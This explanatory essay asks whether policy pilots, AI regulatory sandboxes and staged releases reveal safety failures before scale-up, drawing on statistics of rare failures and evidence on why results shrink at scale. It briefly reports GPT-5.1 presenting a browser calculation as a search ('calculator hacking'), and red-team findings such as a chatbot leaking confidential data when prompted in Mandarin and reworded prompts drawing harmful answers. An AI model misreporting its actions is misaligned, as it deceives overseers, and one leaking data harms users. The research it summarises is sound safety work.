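# Do Pilot Programmes and Sandboxes Surface AI Safety Lessons Before Scale-Up?

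## What are pilots and sandboxes, and what counts as a safety lesson?

A pilot is a trial of a policy or technology in a few places, or with a limited number of users, before a decision on wider use. Scale-up, which may follow, means that a government rolls the policy out nationally or a company releases the product to everyone. Governments have run pilots of health services, farm insurance and carbon markets. Since 2016, financial regulators have also run regulatory sandboxes, a version of the pilot for private firms, and other regulators have adopted them for artificial intelligence (AI). The argument for starting small is that mistakes do less damage. The concern is that the people who run a trial usually want it to go well, and they also choose where it happens, who takes part and what to measure.

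### Forms of trial

The simplest form is the policy pilot. *Policy experiments trade off between rigour and relevance* (Ettelt and Mays, 2013) studies an English example, the Partnerships for Older People Projects, in which the National Health Service and local councils worked together to keep older people out of hospital. The projects ran from 2006 to 2009 on a budget of £60 million.

China's version is the experimentation point (*shidian*), a locality where the central government tries a policy before deciding whether to extend it nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) describes the procedure, which starts when a ministry publishes guidelines. The central government usually assigns the sites but sometimes asks for volunteers. It normally names provinces, which then pick particular cities or counties to run the trial. Each site writes its own action plan, and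 the ministry may repeat the trial in several waves. Carbon emissions trading went through this process between 2011 and 2021. If a policy does well, some sites become "demonstration zones" that the central government promotes to the rest of the country. Policies that do badly stop spreading, but the government explicitly cancels few of them, so officials may never have to write down what went wrong.

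A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which selected firms test a product for a set time, with guidance from regulators and sometimes relief from rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, opened the first one. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers several tests of robo-advice, meaning financial advice from an algorithm. In one test, customers received the algorithm's report immediately but were told not to act on it until a qualified adviser had checked it and a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. A shadow run is more cautious, because the system processes real cases in real conditions but nobody acts on its output.

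In live testing, a firm tries a nearly market-ready product with real customers while a regulator watches. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* distinguishes this from the regulator's Supercharged Sandbox, which gives firms at an earlier stage computing power and synthetic data. According to the FCA (2026), eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, joined the second round of live tests in April 2026. Their projects range from credit-score insights to payments by AI agents. The FCA's original sandbox also put products in front of real customers, so live testing differs from it mainly in how finished the product has to be.

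In a staged release, a company chooses to release a product in steps, starting with a few users or a weaker version, and looks for problems before the next step. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, a text generator, publishing successively larger versions between February and November 2019.

| Form | Who chooses the participants | Relief from rules | Exposure of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy pilot | The government body behind the policy | Only if the policy needs it | Yes, people who use the service at the pilot sites |
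| Experimentation point | Central ministries, then provincial governments | The site follows the trial policy in place of the national one | Yes, everyone in the locality whom the policy covers |
| Regulatory sandbox | The regulator, from firms that apply | Sometimes | Usually a limited number of customers; none if the test uses only synthetic data |
| Live testing | The regulator, from applicants with a mature product | Possible, case by case | Yes, real customers |
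| Staged release | The company | None | Yes, the early users |

People most associate sandboxes with relief from rules, but schemes differ in how much they offer. The tool the FCA used most in its first year was restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the test and for which a firm must still qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* explains that Utah's AI office can go further by exempting a company from state rules for up to two years, capping its fines and giving it time to correct violations. Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox mainly brings developers and outside testers together to work out common ways of evaluating products. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, acknowledges that there is no universally accepted definition of a sandbox. It is therefore hard to tell from the label alone what a given scheme could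 find.

### Origins and spread

The Chinese practice goes back to the land reform of the 1940s, which the Communist Party carried out region by region because it lacked the capacity to do it everywhere at once. The Party adapted the policy along the way, and this method became known as "from point to surface". In the 1980s and 1990s, Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun made trial before national adoption a core principle of economic reform. Financial regulators borrowed the word "sandbox" from programmers, who test code in a closed environment where it cannot damage the wider system, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025). In Britain, the Government Office for Science recommended the idea and the Treasury asked the FCA whether it was feasible. The FCA responded that November in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), and applications opened in June 2016. *Operationalising AI Regulatory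 Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted sandboxes by the early 2020s.

Sandboxes for AI came next. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) counts 90 of them in 39 countries, out of 263 sandboxes of all kinds in 93 countries. Of the 90, 72 are national, whereas the same think tank had found 31 national AI sandboxes in January 2025. Some of that growth may reflect a revised definition, and the earlier survey also included sandboxes that governments had announced but not yet opened. The Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* (2026) classes 46 of the 90 as regulatory, 15 as operational (they supply data and infrastructure for testing) and 13 as a mixture, which leaves 16 without a stated type. More will follow because EU law requires every member state to set up or join at least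 one regulatory sandbox for AI, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026).

### What trials are for

People run trials to learn whether something works, find out how it fails, persuade doubters, help firms comply with the law, and attract investment. A single trial often has to serve several of these purposes.

Testing whether something works requires a different kind of trial from finding out how it fails. A chatbot that answers 99 users in 100 correctly works well on average, but its safety depends on what happens to the hundredth. To measure average performance, an evaluator looks for ordinary sites, a comparison group and one or two outcomes fixed in advance. Finding failures requires difficult sites, some hostile users, and staff who write down things they weren't asked about.

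Research on English policy pilots suggests that finding failures is a low priority. *Policy Pilots and Evaluation*, a seminar report from the Policy Innovation Research Unit (PIRU), lists four purposes that Stefanie Ettelt identified in health and social care: experimentation, early implementation, showing others how to carry out the policy, and learning how to make it operational. A search for failure modes could fit under the first or the last, but it is not listed separately. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences*, concluded from three such programmes that policy makers seemed to use pilots mainly to promote government policy. Ettelt (2014), in *Let's be honest that pilots are not just about testing*, adds that policy makers want defensible proof of success and are uncomfortable with the negative findings that a rigorous evaluation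 can produce. Three programmes in one sector of one country are limited evidence, though the incentive she describes is hardly unique to English health policy.

Sandboxes also serve two commercial purposes. The FCA's founding document promised three benefits for business: a quicker and cheaper route to market, easier access to finance, and more products tested and launched. It also promised a fourth benefit, the chance to build in consumer safeguards. The FCA borrowed estimates from medical technology and drug development that regulatory uncertainty can lengthen the time to market by about a third and cut a firm's valuation by about 15%. The Datasphere Initiative observes that investors read admission to a sandbox as a sign of credibility, so a young company benefits before any test begins. Taking part can also help a firm with compliance. In the EU's scheme, a firm leaves with an exit report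 recording what it tested and learned, which Buscemi and colleagues note it can use as supporting evidence in later audits.

A trial can do well on one of these counts and badly on another because each depends on different evidence. *Judging success in policy pilots* (Australia and New Zealand School of Government, 2022) summarises a framework that separates process success, such as a stable coalition behind a policy, from programme success, meaning that the policy is carried out and achieves its aims. A pilot could therefore win the support of every local council without helping anyone. The FCA's first-year indicators of success included the shares of firms finishing the first round that were heading for a wider launch (about 90%) and had found investors (at least 40%). A scheme could do well on both measures without uncovering any faults.

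The aims of persuading doubters and finding faults conflict most directly. *Trying it out*, the UK Cabinet Office's 2003 review of policy pilots, says that a pilot which reveals a flawed policy should be "viewed as a success rather than a failure", and the Centre for Public Impact's *U-turns* quotes this with approval. An official who set up the pilot to win over doubters would consider the same result a failure.

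### The test for a safety lesson

A failure mode is a specific way a system or its safeguards can go wrong. A safety lesson is knowledge of a failure mode or weak safeguard that is relevant to scale-up and that the decision-maker did not have before the trial. A trial surfaces a safety lesson if it reveals that knowledge early enough to change the decision to scale up or the conditions for doing so.

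The OECD reports that in a Singapore pilot involving 17 companies deploying AI and 16 specialist testers, a chatbot that safely handled English queries leaked confidential information when prompted in Mandarin. This failure mode counts as a safety lesson if the company did not already know about it and could still fix the chatbot or hold it back. Many useful results do not count, such as confirming a fault that was already in everybody's risk assessment or finding that customers do not want the product. A serious fault discovered after a minister has fixed the date and terms of the national roll-out is also too late to count, unless the minister is willing to reopen them.

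A sandbox lesson can inform two decision-makers, the firm and the regulator. Under the FCA's procedure, the firm submits a final report, the regulator reviews it, and the firm then decides whether to offer the product outside the sandbox. The regulator separately decides what the rules for everyone else should be. A firm can learn something and fix its own product but say little about it, in which case the lesson doesn't reach the regulator.

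A safety lesson from a trial can inform the scale-up decision only if five requirements are met: the sites or firms are informative, the conditions are realistic, the measures detect harm, the findings are disclosed honestly, and decision-makers use them. If each requirement were met in four trials out of five, independently of the others, all five would be met in about one trial in three. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a scheme with no glaring defect can still miss most of the lessons it is meant to find.

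The choice of sites affects external validity, the degree to which a trial's result holds for other places, people, times and conditions. Site selection bias is the error that arises when trial sites differ from other sites in ways that affect the result. The most commonly suspected form is positive selection, the choice of sites or participants better placed to succeed than average, which Wang and Yang found in more than 80% of China's policy experiments. Sandboxes can have it by design. To enter AI Live Testing, a firm needs a strong proof of concept, some prior testing and a list of the risks it has identified. These conditions exclude ill-prepared firms, which are the most likely to cause harm once the technology is widespread. The conditions are still sensible when real customers are involved, and the selection panel tries for a mix of large and small firms that broadly represents the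 market. The FCA also warned in 2015 that cautious consumers can distort a trial's results by opting out.

Some findings remain useful despite positive selection. A failure at a rich, well-run site is strong evidence of a wider problem, because weaker sites will probably do no better, but the absence of failure there is poor evidence that other sites will be safe. A search for failure modes should therefore include some of the sites where trouble is most likely, although a representative sample is suitable for estimating the average effect.

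Realistic conditions are hard to maintain because of trial effort, the extra money, staff or attention that a trial receives but that will not be available after scale-up. Firms in AI Live Testing work with FCA specialists and with Advai, an AI testing company, but later adopters may have neither. Safeguards create a similar problem. In the robo-advice tests, the human adviser protected customers from bad recommendations, so nobody could observe what customers would have done with them. A more realistic test would have left customers more exposed to those recommendations.

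The adviser did help with measurement, since every correction marked a recommendation that the algorithm had got wrong. If the firm had recorded only sign-ups and satisfaction, the errors might have gone unnoticed, and the FCA reports that many firms used their tests to gauge consumer uptake and commercial viability. Once errors are found, disclosing them depends on people who could lose by it. The Datasphere Initiative lists intellectual property, confidentiality and liability among the concerns that keep companies out of sandboxes. A regulator that promises discretion to attract them can tell the public less afterwards. Some supervisors publish their conclusions, while others share them only within government.

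The last step is to use the finding, which is easier inside a firm than outside it. In one robo-advice test, an adviser's corrections could go straight back into the algorithm. But only a regulator or legislature can change a rule that binds a whole industry. The OECD reports that turning sandbox results into better regulation remains difficult even in Korea, which has run regulatory experiments across many sectors.

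## Which failures can a small trial detect?

Nobody can learn from a failure that doesn't happen during the trial, so the size of a trial limits what it can find. Suppose that a system fails at random in a share p of its uses and that each use is independent of the others. One use goes well with probability 1 − p, two uses in a row go well with probability (1 − p)², and n uses go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that a trial of n uses shows at least one failure is therefore

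1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations. A trial of 5,000 conversations has about a 39% chance of showing any dangerous advice, so it will probably show none. The trial would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance. If people then hold 10 million conversations with the chatbot after its release, about 1,000 of them will contain dangerous advice.

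| True failure rate | Chance that 5,000 uses show a failure | Uses needed for a 95% chance | Expected failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 3 million | 10 |

### What a clean record proves

When a trial records no failures, the people running it still want to know how high the failure rate could be. They usually look for the highest failure rate, p, that would still give a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n cases, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended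 it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations, and noted that it holds for more than 30 patients.

After 5,000 uses without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000. Over 10 million uses, that would mean up to 6,000 failures, though there could be none. Drug regulators use this calculation to assign a frequency to some side effects that appear only after a drug is on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the result can make such effects look more common than they are.

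The rule also applies to subgroups, but it rules out less because their samples are smaller. The Singapore chatbot was safe in English but not in Mandarin. If 100 of a trial's 5,000 conversations are in Mandarin and all of them go well, the failure rate in Mandarin could still be 3 in 100.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known use of this arithmetic in technology policy. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take the same fleet about 5 billion miles, or 225 years, and even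 then a fleet that was 20% safer would have only a 50% chance of passing.

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Robotaxi companies have since driven far more, but the calculation still explains why nobody could have settled the question about deaths before putting the cars on the road. Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would have been enough to compare injury rates if the cars had performed perfectly.

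### Three ways the formula goes wrong

All these figures are optimistic, because real trials rarely meet the conditions behind them. First, the cases are often dependent. Suppose 50 clinics each use a diagnostic system on 100 patients, for a total of 5,000 uses, and the system fails only at clinics where it clashes with the record-keeping software. If one clinic in 100 has such software, the trial has about a 39% chance of including one. The 5,000 uses are no more likely to reveal this fault than 50 uses, one at each clinic, and adding patients at the same clinics would not help.

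The failures of language models cluster too. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) builds its test method on the finding that errors concentrate in particular kinds of input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rephrase harmful requests and found that even a change of wording can matter. They estimated that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, gave a harmful answer about once in a million tries to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but about one time in five to one rewording of it. A tester who asked the original question 10,000 times would probably have seen no harmful answers, and so no sign of the risk from the rewording.

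A trial can also miss failures because its staff don't recognise them. If staff recognise only a share d of the failures, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − dp)^n. If they spot one in five of the dangerous answers from the chatbot above, a trial of 5,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of finding the fault. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly staff looked for harm in any trial that reports none, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

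*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers replay past ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model and check its replies. They also search real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour after release. By the rule of three, a sample of about 700,000 conversations should include at least one case of any misbehaviour more common than 1 in 233,000. But the researchers assumed that their automated audit would reliably recognise a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. This assumption, together with an allowance for several new kinds at once, raised the threshold to about 1 in 35,000.

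The third problem is that conditions change. Trial data describe the system, its users and its surroundings at the time of the trial, and if the sites are unrepresentative, the data are a poor guide to wider use from the start. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search, which they call calculator hacking. This behaviour appeared with that model and was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. A trial of the previous model could have run for years without revealing it. Software companies update their products often, so the results of a sandbox test may be out of date by the time the regulator has reviewed them.

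### Forecasting failures that did not occur

A developer can learn more from a small trial by measuring near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, do this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that a prompt will produce a dangerous answer, which they call the elicitation probability, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it did. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 would normally pass as safe, but here it has an elicitation probability of 0.001.

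The researchers then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts. They convert each prompt's probability p of producing a dangerous answer into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. They fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the highest score by about the same amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 prompts has a score of −2, which means a dangerous answer about once in 1,600 tries. If the worst of 1,000 prompts has a score of −1.5, or about one in 90, the line puts the worst of 100,000 at −0.5, or about one in five. A trial of 1,000 prompts might well produce no dangerous answers, but the developer would know to expect them at larger scale.

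To test the method, the researchers generated large sets of prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their tests of the single worst prompt, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low makes a dangerous product look safe. The method also worked fairly well for power-seeking and similar behaviour in multiple-choice questions, though a model's answers there may differ from what it would do in practice.

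An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is much better than reporting zero. The more serious limitation is that the small and large sets came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study what happens when users change their behaviour. Most of their tests also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that took little computation.

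In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. They argue that low forecasts are to be expected when the small sample lacks a rare kind of prompt. In one of their experiments, especially dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of the total. By the formula above, a sample of 44 prompts has about a 13% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 891 has about a 94% chance. If the small sample contains none, a line through its highest scores describes only the ordinary prompts. They propose training the model so that its worst behaviour is easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecasting error about 60-fold in a game where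 a small model had to keep a password secret, but they haven't tried it on the largest models.

Other researchers have tried to measure rare failures directly. Angell and colleagues make a deliberately unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, collect its harmful answers, and weight each answer by how likely the original model would be to give it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repeated sampling, and can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a regulator running a sandbox will usually lack. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use as few as 200 queries and do not need the weights. However, they generate their prompts from a mathematical distribution and measure only runaway length and repetition. They caution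 that their probabilities are not estimates of how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

The most demanding test so far is by Williams and colleagues, because they compared their forecasts with what real users later encountered. Their OpenAI paper, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the typical forecast across several releases was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, they predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, an error of about 21-fold. They attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated software and the live product, which they expect to fix. Overall, their forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, but they were more accurate for most of the behaviours that changed substantially.

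OpenAI says that even this method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that rate could occur almost 5,000 times daily. Forecasting greatly extends what a small trial can detect, but only for failures already present in some form in the sample.

### Failures that no larger trial would show

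Some failures depend on a system being in general use. Four kinds are especially important, and adding more users to a trial would do little to reveal them.

**Attackers who wait.** An attacker weighs the cost of an attack against the gain. Suppose it costs $50,000 to find a way of tricking a payment assistant, and a successful attack yields $1 per user. With 1,000 users the attack would lose money, so nobody tries it and the trial records no attacks. Doubling the trial to 2,000 users would still show none. With 10 million users, the attack is very profitable. Google's early search ranking similarly treated a link as an honest recommendation, which worked well until a high ranking was worth money. Businesses then built "link farms", networks of pages created to link to one another. Jones and colleagues used attackers who did not adapt, and they note that real attackers may adjust their prompts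 to the model.

Systems that behave sensibly on their own can still cause trouble when they interact. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs to price the same biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the competitor's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each round of adjustments therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the book eventually reached more than $23 million. Neither seller would have found the problem by testing its program on more books against human competitors. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of systems. Ten AI agents can form 45 pairs, while 10,000 can form about 50 million.

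Suppose an AI model fails on one day in 1,000, at every hospital that uses it. A trial at five hospitals for 100 days has about a 10% chance of including such a day. A trial at 1,000 hospitals for 100 days has the same chance, because only the number of days matters. But the small trial would not show how serious the failure would be at scale, because neighbouring hospitals could take urgent patients from the five, whereas those patients would have nowhere to go if every hospital lost the system.

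In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a computer security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Sending the update to a few customers first would have revealed the fault within minutes, and the company later adopted staged releases. But a small release would not have shown how airlines and hospitals cope when so many computers fail on the same morning.

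**Slow drift.** A system can become less safe while its software stays the same, because the world around it changes or the people checking it become less careful. If a failure rate starts at 1 in 100,000 and doubles every six months, it reaches about 1 in 1,600 after three years, but a three-month trial would cover only the beginning. Ten times as many users would make the estimate of the early rate more precise but would not reveal the later rise. Google Flu Trends, a service launched in 2008 to estimate flu cases from web searches, matched official figures well at first. By the winter of 2012–13 it was predicting about twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the official figures showed, and researchers partly blamed changes Google had made to its search engine. Williams and colleagues likewise found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during the life of one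 ChatGPT model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments after release may explain some of this.

### Where a trial is the right tool

Trials are well suited to failures that are frequent, quick, visible and local. If a form-filling assistant misreads one form in 100, for example, a few hundred uses will almost certainly reveal the fault. Someone will notice when a form comes back, and the harm is limited to the people whose forms it misread. When a failure lacks one of these properties, it helps to ask what a larger or longer trial would add.

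| Failure | What a larger or longer trial adds | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and visible | Little, because a small trial is enough | No other source needed |
| Rare, with independent cases | Better odds, roughly in proportion to the number of uses | Forecasts from near misses |
| Frequent but hard to notice | Little unless someone checks the output | Audits of a sample of cases |
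| Attack on a popular system | Nothing until the system is worth attacking | Testers paid to attack it |
| Interaction between systems | Nothing unless the other systems take part | Simulations with many systems |
| Shared model failing everywhere | More days help, more sites do not | Drills for a general outage |
| Slow drift | More months help, more users do not | Monitoring after scale-up |

The alternatives to a small trial also have drawbacks. Testers who are paid to attack a system can find a failure that ordinary users would take years to encounter, but their success rate is a poor guide to how often the failure will occur, because they choose their inputs to cause trouble. Monitoring catches a failure only after scale-up, when it may already be harming people. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing that delay by tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use, so that a developer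 can see the risk of a dangerous answer rising before the model gives one.

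## Why do results change when a trial is scaled up?

A trial large enough to detect a failure can still misestimate how often it will happen in wider use. The trial sites may be unusual, people may put in effort during the trial that they can't sustain, or the programme may change when a government or company extends it. Benefits usually drop when a programme is scaled up, which specialists in putting research into practice call the "voltage effect" (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019, *The Science of Using Science*).

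### One pilot, three errors

Suppose an AI tool for reading scans makes a harmful error in 0.1% of cases in well-staffed hospitals, which are 30% of all hospitals, and in 1% of cases elsewhere. If every hospital handles the same number of cases, the national error rate is

0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 1% = 0.73%

If the health ministry runs its pilot only in well-staffed hospitals, it will find a rate of about 0.1%.

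Now suppose the developer sends the pilot hospitals extra staff, who catch half the errors before they harm patients. If the ministry counts only the errors the staff miss, the pilot's measured error rate falls to 0.05%. After the pilot, the extra staff leave. To save money, the ministry also drops one of the tool's automatic checks from the national version, which doubles the error rate everywhere.

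| Conditions | Error rate | Errors per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed hospitals with extra staff (the pilot) | 0.05% | 500 |
| Well-staffed hospitals without extra staff | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| All hospitals | 0.73% | 7,300 |
| All hospitals, with one check removed | 1.46% | 14,600 |

The ministry expected 500 errors per million cases and got 14,600, about 29 times as many, although nobody falsified anything. The choice of hospitals accounted for a factor of 7.3, and the extra staff and the missing check each accounted for a factor of two.

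Site selection bias is the part of the gap that comes from the choice of hospitals. Let τ_s be the effect at site s (here, the error rate), and let D_s be 1 if the site is in the trial and 0 if it is not. The bias is the average effect in the chosen sites minus the average in all sites:

Bias = E[τ_s | D_s = 1] − E[τ_s]

In the hospital example, this gap is 0.1% − 0.73%, or −0.63 percentage points. It is negative because the pilot makes the tool look safer than it is. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) instead compares the chosen sites with the ones left out, but the two gaps are zero in the same circumstances.

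The formula can be rearranged to show where the bias comes from. The average of D_s × τ_s over all sites equals P(D_s = 1) × E[τ_s | D_s = 1], because sites outside the trial contribute nothing. Subtracting P(D_s = 1) × E[τ_s] gives the covariance of D_s and τ_s, which measures whether the chosen sites tend to have larger or smaller effects than the rest. So

Bias = Cov(D_s, τ_s) / P(D_s = 1)

The covariance is zero if the effect is the same everywhere, or if the choice of sites is unrelated to the effect. A trial in very unusual towns is therefore unbiased if what makes them unusual doesn't influence the result. Choosing sites at random removes the bias on average, and even a small random sample helps. For example, three hospitals picked at random from the whole country would have a 97% chance of including at least one where the tool fails in 1% of cases.

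### Why the first energy reports worked best

Site selection bias is usually hard to measure because few organisations test the same programme in dozens of places. The American company Opower did so with letters posted to households, which compared their electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in homes of similar size and gave tips for using less. By February 2013, 58 electricity suppliers had tried the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. In each trial, the households that received letters were chosen at random, so the measured savings at each site are reliable. The letters were much the same everywhere, so differences between sites probably had little to do with changes to the programme.

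Allcott used data on 508,000 households from the first ten sites, which had cut electricity use by about 1.7% on average, to predict the electricity savings at the next 101. He used two methods to adjust for differences between households, such as the size of the home and whether it had electric heating. The later sites saved 1.26%. One method's prediction was 0.41 percentage points too high, an error of about a third, and the other's was 0.66 points too high, an error of about a half. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's electricity savings by $560 million to $920 million.

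One cause was that suppliers often deliberately began with their heaviest users, who had the most electricity to save, and then extended the letters to other customers. The other causes were accidental. People in richer and more environmentally minded areas responded more strongly to the letters, and suppliers in those areas were also quicker to sign up. For-profit suppliers mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked and states had tightened their conservation rules. Their customers responded less, perhaps because those customers took less notice of their supplier. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 suppliers to sign the first ten, and neither side knew much about where the letters would work best.

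Statistical adjustment helped little. One of Allcott's methods moved the forecast further from the truth. It raised the forecast because electric heating was more common at the later sites, and homes with electric heating had saved more. Known characteristics of the suppliers explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. Even as more sites were added in the order they joined, their average remained a worse guide to all 111 sites than a random sample of the same size until only the last 10 to 30 were missing.

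The participants in a trial can also differ from the people a larger programme would serve. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues point out that people who expect to benefit most from a programme are the cheapest to recruit, so a researcher with a fixed budget will tend to recruit them even without trying to exaggerate the result. They also describe studies that targeted adolescent women and found that fortified salt reduced anaemia. A later study of a broader population found no effect.

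### Who runs the programme

A pilot in Kenya randomly assigned who ran the programme, so unusual sites can't explain its results. In 2009 the government announced that it would hire teachers on short contracts outside the civil service. Such teachers cost less, and in theory they work harder because a school can decline to keep them. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports on the pilot, which covered 192 state primary schools. Of these, 64 were randomly assigned to receive a contract teacher through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity, and 64 to receive one on an identical contract through the government. The other 64 received none.

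In the charity's schools, test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. In the government's schools, they rose by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. These figures adjust for scores before the pilot, when the government's schools happened to be somewhat ahead. Without the adjustment, the gains are 0.15 and 0.12, and most of the gap disappears. Bold and colleagues give good reasons for adjusting, but the contrast is less certain than the headline figures suggest.

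The contract-teacher pilot's results may have changed at scale for two reasons, one political and one administrative. In October 2010, four months into the pilot, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, and in September 2011 these teachers became permanent employees. Contract teachers in the government's part of the pilot had reason to expect the same, so they were probably less worried about losing their jobs. A charity's trial in 64 schools was very unlikely to provoke a national union, so this obstacle appeared only because the programme was expanding. The government also made fewer monitoring visits than the charity and paid its teachers later, although only the late pay was associated with weaker test results.

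Governments also make extra effort during trials, as the charity did by managing more closely. Wang and Yang found that Chinese local governments spent almost 5% more in the relevant policy area during a trial but did not repeat the increase when the policy went national.

A programme can also keep its name while its content changes. Tennessee got good results when it reduced class sizes in a well-known randomised trial. It then gave its poorest school districts money to do the same, but Al-Ubaydli and colleagues report that the districts didn't spend it on smaller classes. Average class size fell only from 26 to 25, and test scores did not improve. California did reduce its classes, but it needed so many new teachers at once that it hired people with little experience or training, and the gains were much smaller than in Tennessee's trial. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues recommend that researchers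 list a programme's essential components before anyone expands it, and explain to staff why each one matters. Expansion can also help a programme. For example, the cost per school of a behaviour-support scheme in American schools fell as states learned to train and coach staff locally.

### Results that were too good to begin with

Sometimes an effect appears to shrink because the first estimate was too high. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examined trials of nudges, which are small changes in how people receive a choice, such as a reminder or a reworded letter. It compared trials published in academic journals with every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test such changes for governments. The data cover 126 trials and 23 million people. In the journals, the average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points,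 a 33.4% increase. In the nudge units, the average was 1.4 points, an 8.0% increase.

*Scaling Nudges* (2025) cites DellaVigna and Linos's study as evidence that nudges have less impact at scale than people had hoped. But DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Suppose a nudge raises take-up by 1.4 points, and a small trial estimates this effect with a standard error of 4 points. The estimate will be statistically significant only if it exceeds about 7.8 points (1.96 × 4). If journals print only significant successes, every published estimate will be more than five times the true effect, even if each researcher was careful and honest.

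The two groups of trials also tested different nudges, which accounts for most of the remaining gap. In an earlier version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) mention that some academic nudges relied on personal contact, whereas government teams often had to use letters. Most of the people they asked to forecast the nudge units' results guessed too high, but professional nudge designers were almost exactly right. Officials who want to know what will still work after a trial is expanded could therefore ask people who have already expanded one.

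Al-Ubaydli and colleagues attribute shrinking effects to unrepresentative participants, unrepresentative conditions and a problem they call statistical inference. Each researcher's error may average zero, but a government usually adopts the programme with the largest measured effect, which is more likely than the others to have been inflated by chance. This overestimate tends to grow as more researchers compete. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the value of the prize the most.

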